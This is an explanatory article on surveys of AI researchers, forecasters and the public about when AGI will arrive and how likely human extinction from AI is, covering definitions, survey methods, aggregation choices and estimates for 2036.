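# Expert and public estimates of AGI by around 2036 and of human extinction from AI

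## What exactly is being estimated?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. Since 2016, researchers have repeatedly asked AI specialists, experienced forecasters and the public when they expect AGI and how likely they think AI is to cause human extinction. Many of the estimates come from a few projects. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, each time surveying people who had recently published at leading AI venues. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which subject specialists debated with "superforecasters", people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The same institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel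 (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public.

The risk estimates range from well under 1% to more than 50%. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but some arises because people were answering different questions. Organisers define the technology, the disaster and the period differently, and headlines tend to omit these definitions.

### What has to arrive

AGI has no agreed threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), treats it as a family of related concepts and lists eight. The review's own working definition, systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, is fairly loose. LEAP's definition is much stricter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI means a commercially available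 system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, measured against human performance in 2025, and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

ESPAI uses a different term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey tells respondents to ignore work for which being human is itself the qualification, such as sitting on a jury, and to think of "feasibility, not adoption". On a plain reading, "every task" includes physical tasks, so HLMI requires software and robots that cost less than human workers.

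In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first ESPAI round, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues took the term from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. The earlier definition only required a machine to do most human professions about as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues deliberately chose a harder definition and noted that surveys using the easier one should, other things being equal, produce earlier dates. The two definitions are easy to confuse, and in one passage Sarma and colleagues attach the older, easier wording to results that AI Impacts obtained with the harder one.

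Full automation of labor (FAOL), the other ESPAI milestone, is reached when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Sarma and colleagues take FAOL to require economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's definition requires only that the machines "could be built". Because an occupation is made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Respondents nevertheless put it much later. For the round that AI Impacts fielded in December 2024, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of FAOL by 2098. It adds that the researchers who ran the survey find the size of the gap unclear. The survey's date for machines overtaking human workers therefore differs by 56 years depending on which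 milestone is used.

A forecast date also depends on which stage the forecaster has in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide use in products and workplaces, and both from measurable effects on the economy or on security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. The length of the lag is also uncertain. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across the sector, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

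The year 2036, which recurs in this literature, began as a foundation's planning horizon. In May 2016, as the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was preparing to make AI risk a priority, Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. He meant AI that brings about a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, which might happen without machines matching people at everything. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, restated the forecast as "by 2036". Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, later written for Open Philanthropy, kept the year "for concreteness and historical reasons" but changed the target to AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task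 as well as any human, at no greater cost. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors*, a study of Davidson's model, also reports its result for 2036. The year has no special technical significance, and it is now ten years away instead of twenty.

### What would count as disaster

The XPT's organisers defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, so it could include cases where some people survived, unlike the ordinary meaning of the word. This is still the narrowest outcome in the major studies, and the XPT's extinction figures are also among the lowest.

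ESPAI's main risk question is broader, covering "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A future in which billions of people live on but machines permanently make all the important decisions could count. Philosophers have a related notion, existential catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the scholarship, gives Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves considers and rejects a simpler definition that counts only human extinction. Although the XPT's name refers to existential risk, its headline estimates included no question of this broader kind. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think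 about existential risks*, Karger, who led the work, says his team divided the subject into extinction and mass death.

The XPT defined a "catastrophe" as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. At today's population, that is more than 800 million deaths. According to Astral Codex Ten, probably nothing in recorded history would qualify, since the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity but took decades.

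Other researchers use "catastrophic" for far smaller events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study (a survey in successive rounds) of 272 experts. Its examples of a catastrophic outcome are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. That death toll is about 800 times lower than the XPT's, and the financial threshold can be met without any deaths. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* gives the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 10% chance that AI kills everyone, potentially within a decade, then presents the Delphi study's 10% chance of catastrophic harm as a less alarming estimate. The percentages are the same, but they refer to very different events. The Delphi experts also put the chance of catastrophic harm above 10% for each of 18 separate risks.

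The fourth outcome is a label on a scale. ESPAI respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point, then divide their probability among five long-run results for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Extinction is only an example, so each respondent decides what else counts as extremely bad, which might include permanent tyranny or a world of immense suffering.

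In the 2023 round, the median answer was 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome and 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment. Neither question was about extinction alone, but according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines that followed were variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

These outcomes overlap, but they can't all be ranked from broadest to narrowest. Extinction is included in "extinction or severe disempowerment", so nobody can consistently give extinction a higher probability than the combined outcome over the same period. Disempowerment and the XPT's catastrophe can each happen without the other. Humanity could lose control without a wave of deaths, or it could suffer a billion deaths and recover. A forecaster can therefore consistently give 2% to catastrophe and 15% to extinction or disempowerment.

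### By when, and on what condition

The XPT's questions had end dates of 2030, 2050 and 2100. ESPAI's general risk question has no end date, so it covers everything AI might ever do, though in 2023 AI Impacts gave some respondents a version limited to the next 100 years. Lengthening the window can't lower the probability of a given event, and can raise it a lot. A constant risk of 10% per decade would compound to about 65% over a century (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so an estimate of 10% implies much more danger if it covers ten years than if it covers a hundred.

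Public statements by individuals are often harder to compare than survey answers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three from researchers. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said roughly 50%, but the cited statement gives no time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Ranking the three men by their percentages would be a mistake, because Williams might expect regulation, which could put his overall estimate well below 70%, and Irving's 50% might be spread over centuries.

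Williams's figure is a conditional probability, the chance of one thing on the assumption that another holds. An unconditional probability carries no such assumption. The two are connected by multiplication:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 10% risk of extinction if it arrives by then. The chance of both is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. This is less than their total estimate of extinction risk from AI, because it leaves out the risk if AGI arrives after 2036. If they are sure that AGI will come eventually and think a later arrival would be just as dangerous, their total is 10%. The extinction counted in the 5% could also happen after 2036, because that year is the deadline only for AGI.

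LEAP's forecast for AGI has the same two-part form. Its median expert gives an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and a 50% chance that it happens by 2050. Multiplying these by 80% gives unconditional chances of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. These figures are rough because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Readers who see "experts expect AGI by 2050" will probably take it to mean even odds, which is higher than the unconditional estimate.

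Some estimates depend on conditions that are easy to miss. ESPAI respondents estimate the date of HLMI assuming that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", which excludes a world war and perhaps a long ban on research. The "extremely bad" question is conditional on HLMI existing, but the question about extinction or disempowerment is not. Estimates can also depend on policy. Experts in the Delphi study judged that 18 of 24 risks had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome in 2025–2030 under business as usual, compared with five under pragmatic mitigations.

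### Degrees of belief, and how to average them

The probabilities here are subjective, meaning that they express how strongly a person believes something. An insurer can estimate a 40-year-old man's chance of dying this year by counting how many such men died in earlier years, but there are no earlier arrivals of AGI to count. Davidson calls his probabilities "reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances", and Portfolio gives the same warning about ESPAI. Someone who says 5% is as confident in the event as in drawing the one red ball from a bag of twenty.

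The numbers still aren't arbitrary, because they have to obey the rules of probability and a forecaster can derive them from stated assumptions that others can challenge. Davidson, for example, begins his report by treating each year of AI research since 1956 as a trial that could have produced AGI. By the end of 2020, there had been about 64 failures. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by regarding every possible success rate as equally likely, then gives a probability of (64 + 1) / (64 + 16 + 1), about 80%, that the next 16 years fail as well. That leaves 20% for AGI by the end of 2036. But the rule also implies that an observer in 1956 should have given even odds on AGI in the first year, which Davidson thinks is far too high. If the first year's chance is instead set at 1 in 300, a judgment he based on comparisons with other ambitious technologies, the probability for 2036 drops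 to 4%. Counting growth in researchers or computing power, rather than calendar years, raises it. His central estimate was about 8%, and other inputs he found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18%.

Two people can also hold the same probability with different firmness. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that he was fairly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would be at least 1%. A percentage alone in a survey doesn't show how firmly the respondent holds it.

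Researchers can summarize many answers with the median, the mean and the quartiles. If five respondents put the risk of some disaster at 0, 1, 5, 20 and 80 percent, the median, or the middle answer in order of size, is 5%. The mean, the sum divided by five, is about 21%, which is higher than four of the five answers. The quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the group, are 1% and 20%. If the most worried respondent changed their answer from 80% to 30%, the mean would fall to about 11%, but the median would still be 5%.

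Real answers about extinction are skewed in the same way, with many low values and a long tail of high ones. In 2023, AI Impacts found a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or severe disempowerment. The median better represents a typical respondent's view, but it barely reflects how high the most worried respondents' estimates are. Medians also need not add up to 100% across a set of outcomes when exactly one must occur. For the five long-run outcomes of HLMI in the same survey, the means add up to 100%, but the medians add up to 75%.

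## How does a survey of AI researchers produce a date and a probability?

AI Impacts calculated the best-known result of the 2023 ESPAI round, a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, from three numbers that each of 1,714 people entered in an online form. Another analyst could reasonably have done the calculation differently. The extinction figures needed much less processing, since respondents entered a percentage and the organisers reported the median and the mean. Both kinds of result also depend on who received the questions and in what form.

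### Recruiting the researchers

ESPAI's predecessors were all smaller than its 2023 round. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues list polls of AI experts from 2009, 2011 and 2012–13 in the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Müller and Bostrom ran the last of these to learn what "the best experts" expected, and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Their median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

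The ESPAI organisers select people by publication, which avoids having to judge who the best experts are. They write to every author they can reach who published at certain venues in the previous year. At first these were only NeurIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences. (Most machine-learning research appears at conferences, not in journals.) In 2023 they added a third leading conference (ICLR), two broader AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. For that survey, the team collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 8% of the addresses failed, leaving 18,459 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

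Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation deliberately gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. If it had, researchers who worry about AI might have accepted more often than their colleagues, and the risk figures would have been too high. Recipients could still have found out that the survey covered risk, because the invitation linked to earlier rounds, though Grace argues that the linked pages don't emphasize extinction.

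The organisers also paid respondents. They first offered $50, or an equivalent charitable donation, to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. AI Impacts estimates that paying roughly 2,000 people cost about $100,000. Most of the researchers received an advance notice, an invitation on 15 October 2023 and then four reminders before the survey closed on 24 October. Reminders seem to raise the response rate a lot. In 2022, Grace tested different logos on small batches of invitations, though she doesn't claim that this was a careful experiment. Every combination drew replies from 8–9% of recipients, about half the rate that the survey reached after repeated reminders.

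In the 2023 survey, 2,778 people answered at least one question, or 15% of those with working addresses. The 2022 round had 738 respondents, a rate of 17%. For 2016, Grace and colleagues report 259 answers to the HLMI question. A 15% response rate is fairly ordinary for a survey of this size. One analysis of 199 online surveys found a median rate of 26%, and it implied a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors by Baobao Zhang and colleagues had 524 participants from 2,652 invitations, a rate of about 20%. A more recent survey by O'Donovan and colleagues was 53% larger than the 2023 ESPAI, but only 4% of the people contacted took part, according to AI Impacts, which was defending its own methods.

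The 2024 survey had a lower response rate than the 2023 one. Portfolio reports 2,052 replies from 19,874 addresses, about 10%. The 2023 rate was 15%, but that excludes addresses that failed. Counting every address, as the 2024 figure does, lowers it to about 14%. The organisers of the 2024 survey had invited some people by mistake, and removing them cut the number of respondents by nearly a quarter, to 1,580. Many of those who didn't reply were presumably also invited by mistake, so the response rate among eligible researchers is uncertain.

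In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a given question answered it. Drop-out was a bigger problem in 2022. Grace and colleagues report that only 536 of the 738 respondents (73%) reached the end that year.

### Who gets which question

The survey takes about 15 minutes, which is too short for one person to answer every question, so most questions go to a random subset of between 5% and 50% of respondents. In 2023 the survey covered 39 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and each person saw four of them, so each task received about 250 estimates. Many more people answered the questions about HLMI (1,714) and FAOL (774). Because assignment is random, each of these smaller groups should resemble the respondents as a whole, but this doesn't correct for any differences between the respondents and the researchers who ignored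 the invitation.

The question about extinction or severe disempowerment came in three versions. In 2023, 1,321 people answered the general version, 661 answered one that asked only about cases where humans fail to control advanced AI, and 655 answered one limited to the next 100 years. Nearly everyone answered one of the three, so the small groups don't mean that most respondents skipped the subject. The survey was also meant to ask everyone to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of HLMI, and 2,704 people answered that question.

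AI Impacts argues for reading the three versions together, because the danger within 100 years is part of the danger over all time, and losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a disaster. To be consistent, a respondent who answers 5% or more to either narrow version must therefore answer at least 5% to the general question. This supports a lower bound, such as "the median is at least 5%", but it can't combine the three sets of answers into one exact figure.

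The survey asks about dates in two ways. Half of the respondents receive fixed periods and say how likely machines are to reach a milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half receive fixed probabilities and say in how many years the chance will be 10%, 50% and 90%. Each person answers in the same form throughout, to avoid confusion. For the HLMI question, the longest fixed period is 40 years instead of 50. Grace and colleagues explain that this was a mistake in an earlier round, which they have kept so that the rounds stay comparable.

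Fixed years produce later dates. Since nobody knows which form is more accurate, the organisers give the two equal weight.

Before calculating anything, the team cleaned up the answers. When people typed "2033" where the form wanted a number of years, the team subtracted 2023 and recorded 10. It recorded "<20" as 20 and "never" as 100 million years. In 2023, 196 people gave probabilities that fell over time, such as 40% within ten years but 30% within twenty. This is impossible because anything that happens within ten years also happens within twenty, so the team deleted those answers. Seven of the 196 also gave figures that summed to 100%, perhaps because they thought they were dividing one total among the periods.

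### Turning three answers into a curve

One half of the sample gave percentages and the other half gave numbers of years, which can't be averaged together. Survey rounds are also hard to compare, because "within ten years" meant 2032 in the 2022 survey and 2033 in the next one. The organisers solve both problems by converting each person's three answers into a curve that gives a probability for every year. This works for both forms of the question because each answer pairs a probability with a year.

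They chose the gamma distribution for this, a family of curves that statisticians often use for waiting times. In its cumulative form, a gamma curve starts at 0% on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%:

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

Here t is the number of years since the survey and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. The other two symbols are adjustable. The shape, k, determines whether the curve rises straight away or stays low for a while first, and the scale, θ, stretches it over more or fewer years. For each respondent, software looks for the values of k and θ that make the following sum as small as possible, where each p is a probability and each t is the year that goes with it:

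(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 round, reports that the median answers to the fixed-probabilities questions were a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 50. For a respondent who gave those three answers, a gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 years fits well, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at the same points. The curve also gives a probability for years that the respondent never considered, such as about 24% within 10 years.

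That extra figure comes partly from the respondent and partly from the choice of a gamma curve. Respondents entered three numbers and never saw the curves. Every gamma curve also approaches 100% eventually, so none can represent the view of someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that HLMI will never exist.

### Averaging the curves

The organisers then take the average height of all the curves in each year. Suppose that three researchers, Anna, Ben and Carla, answer a survey in 2026. Anna expects HLMI soon. Ben is very unsure. Carla thinks it will probably come around the middle of the century and almost certainly not in the next few years. Their fitted curves have shapes of 3, 1 and 4 and scales of about 3.2, 34.8 and 7.3 years, which give these probabilities:

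| | By 2036 | By 2043 | By 2050 | By 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Ben | 25% | 39% | 50% | 79% |
| Carla | 5% | 21% | 42% | 94% |
| Average | 30% | 50% | 63% | 91% |
| Median | 25% | 39% | 50% | 94% |

The average curve gives both a probability and a date. Its height at a chosen year is the probability by that year, which is 30% for 2036. The date is the year in which the curve reaches a chosen probability. It reaches 50% in 2043, which would be the headline result under ESPAI's method.

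None of the three researchers gave that date. Their 50% years are about 2035 for Anna, 2050 for Ben and 2053 for Carla, so the median is 2050, seven years after the headline date of 2043. Most of the difference comes from Anna, whose 90% probability by 2043 pulls the average up to 50% while Ben and Carla are still well below it. With other curves, the gap could be smaller or reversed. Müller and Bostrom reported a median estimate, so their date and ESPAI's would be different kinds of summary even if both surveys had used the same definition of machine intelligence.

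A few extreme answers can badly distort an average of the researchers' years. In 2023, the mean answer to "in how many years will HLMI be 90% likely?" was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50. Roughly 850 people received the question in that form, and four answers of "never", which the team had recorded as 100 million years, would be enough to produce a mean that large. Extreme answers distort an average of probabilities less, because no answer can be below 0% or above 100%.

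An average of probabilities, however, changes little when a low answer becomes more extreme. In Adamczewski's example, two forecasters say 1% and 10%, which average to 5.5%. If the first says 0.1% instead, a tenfold drop, the average only falls to 5.05%. Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which would give 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. Adamczewski couldn't apply this to ESPAI because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the geometric mean zero however many other respondents disagree.

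An average can also be a probability that few respondents believe. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. An average between them reflects the relative sizes of the two clusters.

### What the 2024 reanalysis changed

AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced Adamczewski's work in December 2024, along with open-source code that lets anyone repeat it. The original analysis relied on notebooks whose steps somebody had to run by hand, in an order nobody had written down.

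Adamczewski first examined how well the curves fit the answers. A curve with two adjustable numbers can match two answers exactly, but usually not three. When a gamma curve fitted badly, it tended to pass through two of the respondent's points and miss the third, which in the fixed-probabilities answers he examined was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it more than 99.9%. The sum of squares counts this as an error of about ten percentage points, no worse than fitting 60% to an answer of 50%, but the odds rose from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1. Distortions this large affected roughly the worst 15% of the fits.

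He tried two remedies. The first measured error with log loss, which penalises misses near 0% and 100% more heavily. The second replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves of his own design, which pass through all three answers exactly. Neither changed the aggregate results much. He admits he doesn't fully understand why, although most of the original fits were acceptable. Averaging is probably part of the reason, because a curve that turns one person's 90% into nearly 100% adds less than ten points to a sum that is then divided by hundreds of respondents.

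Two other decisions had much larger effects. Adamczewski replaced the average of the curves with their median, and he combined the answers about HLMI and FAOL, giving the two questions equal weight. His reason for combining them was that the two questions can pass for different wordings of one. The dates below are the years in which each version reaches a 20%, 50% and 80% chance:

| | 20% | 50% | 80% |
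|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The published paper has 2116 for a 50% chance of FAOL, slightly later than the date in his comparison.)

Answers about FAOL make up half of the mix, so the move from 2047 to 2073 isn't a correction of the HLMI forecast. The effect of using the median is clearer in the 80% column. An average of the HLMI and FAOL curves would have reached 80% between 2110 and 2843. Adamczewski's curve reaches it in 2103, before either of those curves, so the change must come from using the median. The same happens on a small scale with Anna, Ben and Carla, whose median is below their average in 2036 and above it by 2080. Once most people are nearly certain, the median is high, even though a minority of firm sceptics can keep the average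 down for centuries.

Adamczewski has high confidence that the flexible curves are an improvement, but they barely change the result. He has only moderate confidence in combining the two questions and "very low" confidence in using the median, which he chose largely because it gives the same answer whether one takes the median of the probabilities or of the years. The 2047 date therefore depends little on the gamma distribution but much more on the kind of average used, and there is no agreed way to choose one.

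Adamczewski is much more confident that the presentation should change. The original charts drew a narrow band around the average curve, labelled as a 95% confidence interval. The band shows how precisely the survey measured the average of its respondents, and it narrowed in 2023 because the sample had grown, even though opinions hadn't converged. He instead draws the middle half of the individual forecasts. For automation by 2048, a quarter of the forecasts are below 1% and another quarter are above 60%. Some of that spread comes from mixing different forms of the question, so it overstates how much the researchers disagree, but it is much wider than the original band.

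He also recommends quoting two points, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, instead of a single year. Readers tend to remember one date, and he suspected that they were choosing between the survey's dates for HLMI and FAOL. As a rough check, he went through the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint. Seven gave a forecast for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and the seventh also gave the later date for FAOL.

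## How likely do experts think AGI is by about 2036?

Recent forecasts put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 10% to well over 50%. The implied chance is 10–15% among LEAP's experts, 30–40% among AI researchers in the latest surveys, and more than 50% among people who work on AI safety. None of these groups answered a question about 2036, so most of the figures are interpolated from answers about other years.

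### AI researchers

ESPAI's forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) has moved 19 years earlier over four rounds. The dates below come from Portfolio, and the sample sizes come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
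| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (AI Impacts, 2022) reports an expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) that is eight years shorter than in 2016. Six years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date moved only about two years earlier. In the 2023 survey, it moved another 12 years earlier. (Grace and colleagues give this change as 13 years because AI Impacts now gives 2060 for the 2022 survey.) OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which may have changed many minds. However, the organisers also started recruiting from more venues in 2023, so some of the change could come from who answered.

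The 2023 curve reaches 10% in 2027, according to Grace and colleagues, and 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047, according to Adamczewski. A straight line between the last two points gives 29% in 2036 (20 + 30 × 5/16). The curve flattens as it rises, so its value in 2036 should be slightly higher, but even if it kept rising at its 2027–2031 pace of 2.5 points a year, it would reach only 32.5%. About 30% is therefore a reasonable estimate for 2036.

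Estimating the chance of AGI by 2036 from the 2024 round requires combining its 2042 date with a guess about the shape of the curve. If the whole 2023 curve moved five years earlier, the chance would be about 39%. If the curve instead shrank in proportion, with the 50% point 18 years away rather than 24, the chance would be about 35%.

Respondents gave those answers in December 2024, more than 18 months before AI Impacts published them. Portfolio reports that the organisers think the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues ESPAI recruits from. If those researchers expect faster progress than academics do, the survey's estimated date is too late. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may attract people optimistic about their field's potential, which would make the date too early.

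### The LEAP panel

LEAP's organisers picked its experts for their standing in their fields, whereas ESPAI is sent to everyone who published at certain venues. Near its launch in June 2025, the LEAP panel had about 340 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Just over half of the computer scientists and most of the economists are professors, and 20 of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the institute reweights to match the US population. Members answer new questions every month and explain their reasoning, and the project is due to run until 2028.

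The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median year of 2050 if they do. These forecasts imply overall chances of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so the chance by 2036 must be below 20%. A straight line from zero in 2026 to 20% in 2039 gives about 15% for 2036, and a curve that starts slowly gives less, which suggests 10–15%. The panel's superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

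Asking about the panel's agreement may push forecasts later. A member who expects the technology in 2035, but expects colleagues to argue about it until 2040, should answer 2040. Questions of this kind are also easy to misreport. In 2025 the institute announced that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would pick this scenario as the closest match to reality, which doesn't show how likely they thought the scenario was. The institute changed its wording after readers objected.

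In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel's members predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

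Experts now give level 9 or 10 a combined chance of 35% on average, well above the roughly 20% they give AGI by 2039. Some of them may therefore think AI could change the world as much as agriculture did without meeting the panel's definition of AGI. The two figures are only roughly comparable, though, because the 35% is a mean and the 20% comes from medians.

The panel also forecast results on a benchmark from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The benchmark estimates how long a software task a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need. For an 80% success rate, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added an estimate of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In less than three weeks,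 the record had risen by more than four fifths of the amount the median expert expected by the end of 2026. Experts who had seen that result might have given earlier dates for AGI, though a single benchmark on software tasks covers much less than "every primarily non-physical occupation".

### Safety specialists, forecasting sites and company leaders

In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential risk gave much earlier dates. The organisers described them as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety and related work. Each estimated the year by which there would be a 50% chance that machines could be built to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2033 and the latest was 2045. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, so about three quarters of the group saw at least an even chance by 2036.

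People who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to work on AI safety than people who think it is a century away, so this group was likely to give early dates. A critic of the survey also complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared the organisers' outlook. The results are good evidence of what this community believes, but not of what AI researchers in general believe.

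Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, give dates close to theirs. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) reports that in February 2026, about 2,000 Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Metaculus's own list of questions from 26 July 2026 shows a median forecast of October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for "weakly general AI".

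These Metaculus questions define AGI by a list of tests. The stronger version requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a model car from instructions, answer exam questions across many subjects and solve programming problems. The weaker version has easier tests and no robotics. A system might pass every test on either list and still be unable to do most people's jobs.

The news site Cybernews ran another poll in October 2026, of 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian press report, 22.3% of respondents think AGI already exists, 24.3% expect it within two years and 19.4% expect it in three to five. In total, 66% expect AGI by 2031, which is different from giving it a 66% probability by then. The poll also defines AGI loosely, as a system at least as good as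 a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks, and more than a fifth of respondents thought existing systems met that definition.

In the same poll, 52.4% thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% and 52.4% add up to more than 100%, at least 18% of the respondents must hold both views. So some researchers think today's methods are insufficient but still don't expect AGI to arrive late.

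The heads of AI companies mostly give early forecasts. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* lists Elon Musk of xAI as predicting AGI by the end of 2026 and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as giving it about a 50% chance by 2030. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record, gives it about 28% by 2030. The list also includes a sceptic, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, but even he puts AGI "a decade out", or roughly 2036.

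### The figures side by side

Participants in the XPT, which ended before ChatGPT appeared, estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave 1% by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050, and the median expert gave 3% and 45.5%. The 2036 values in the table are linear interpolations between these estimates.

| Group | Date | Sample | What has to happen | Chance by 2036 |
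|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | 27–32 | Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | About 7%, interpolated |
| XPT experts | 2022 | 12–15 | Same | About 16%, interpolated |
| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | 1,714 answers on HLMI | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | About 30%, interpolated |
| ESPAI 2024 | December 2024 | 1,580 respondents | Same | 35–39%, estimated from the 50% date |
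| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Panel of about 340 | Most panellists agree that AI outperforms top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 10–15%, interpolated |
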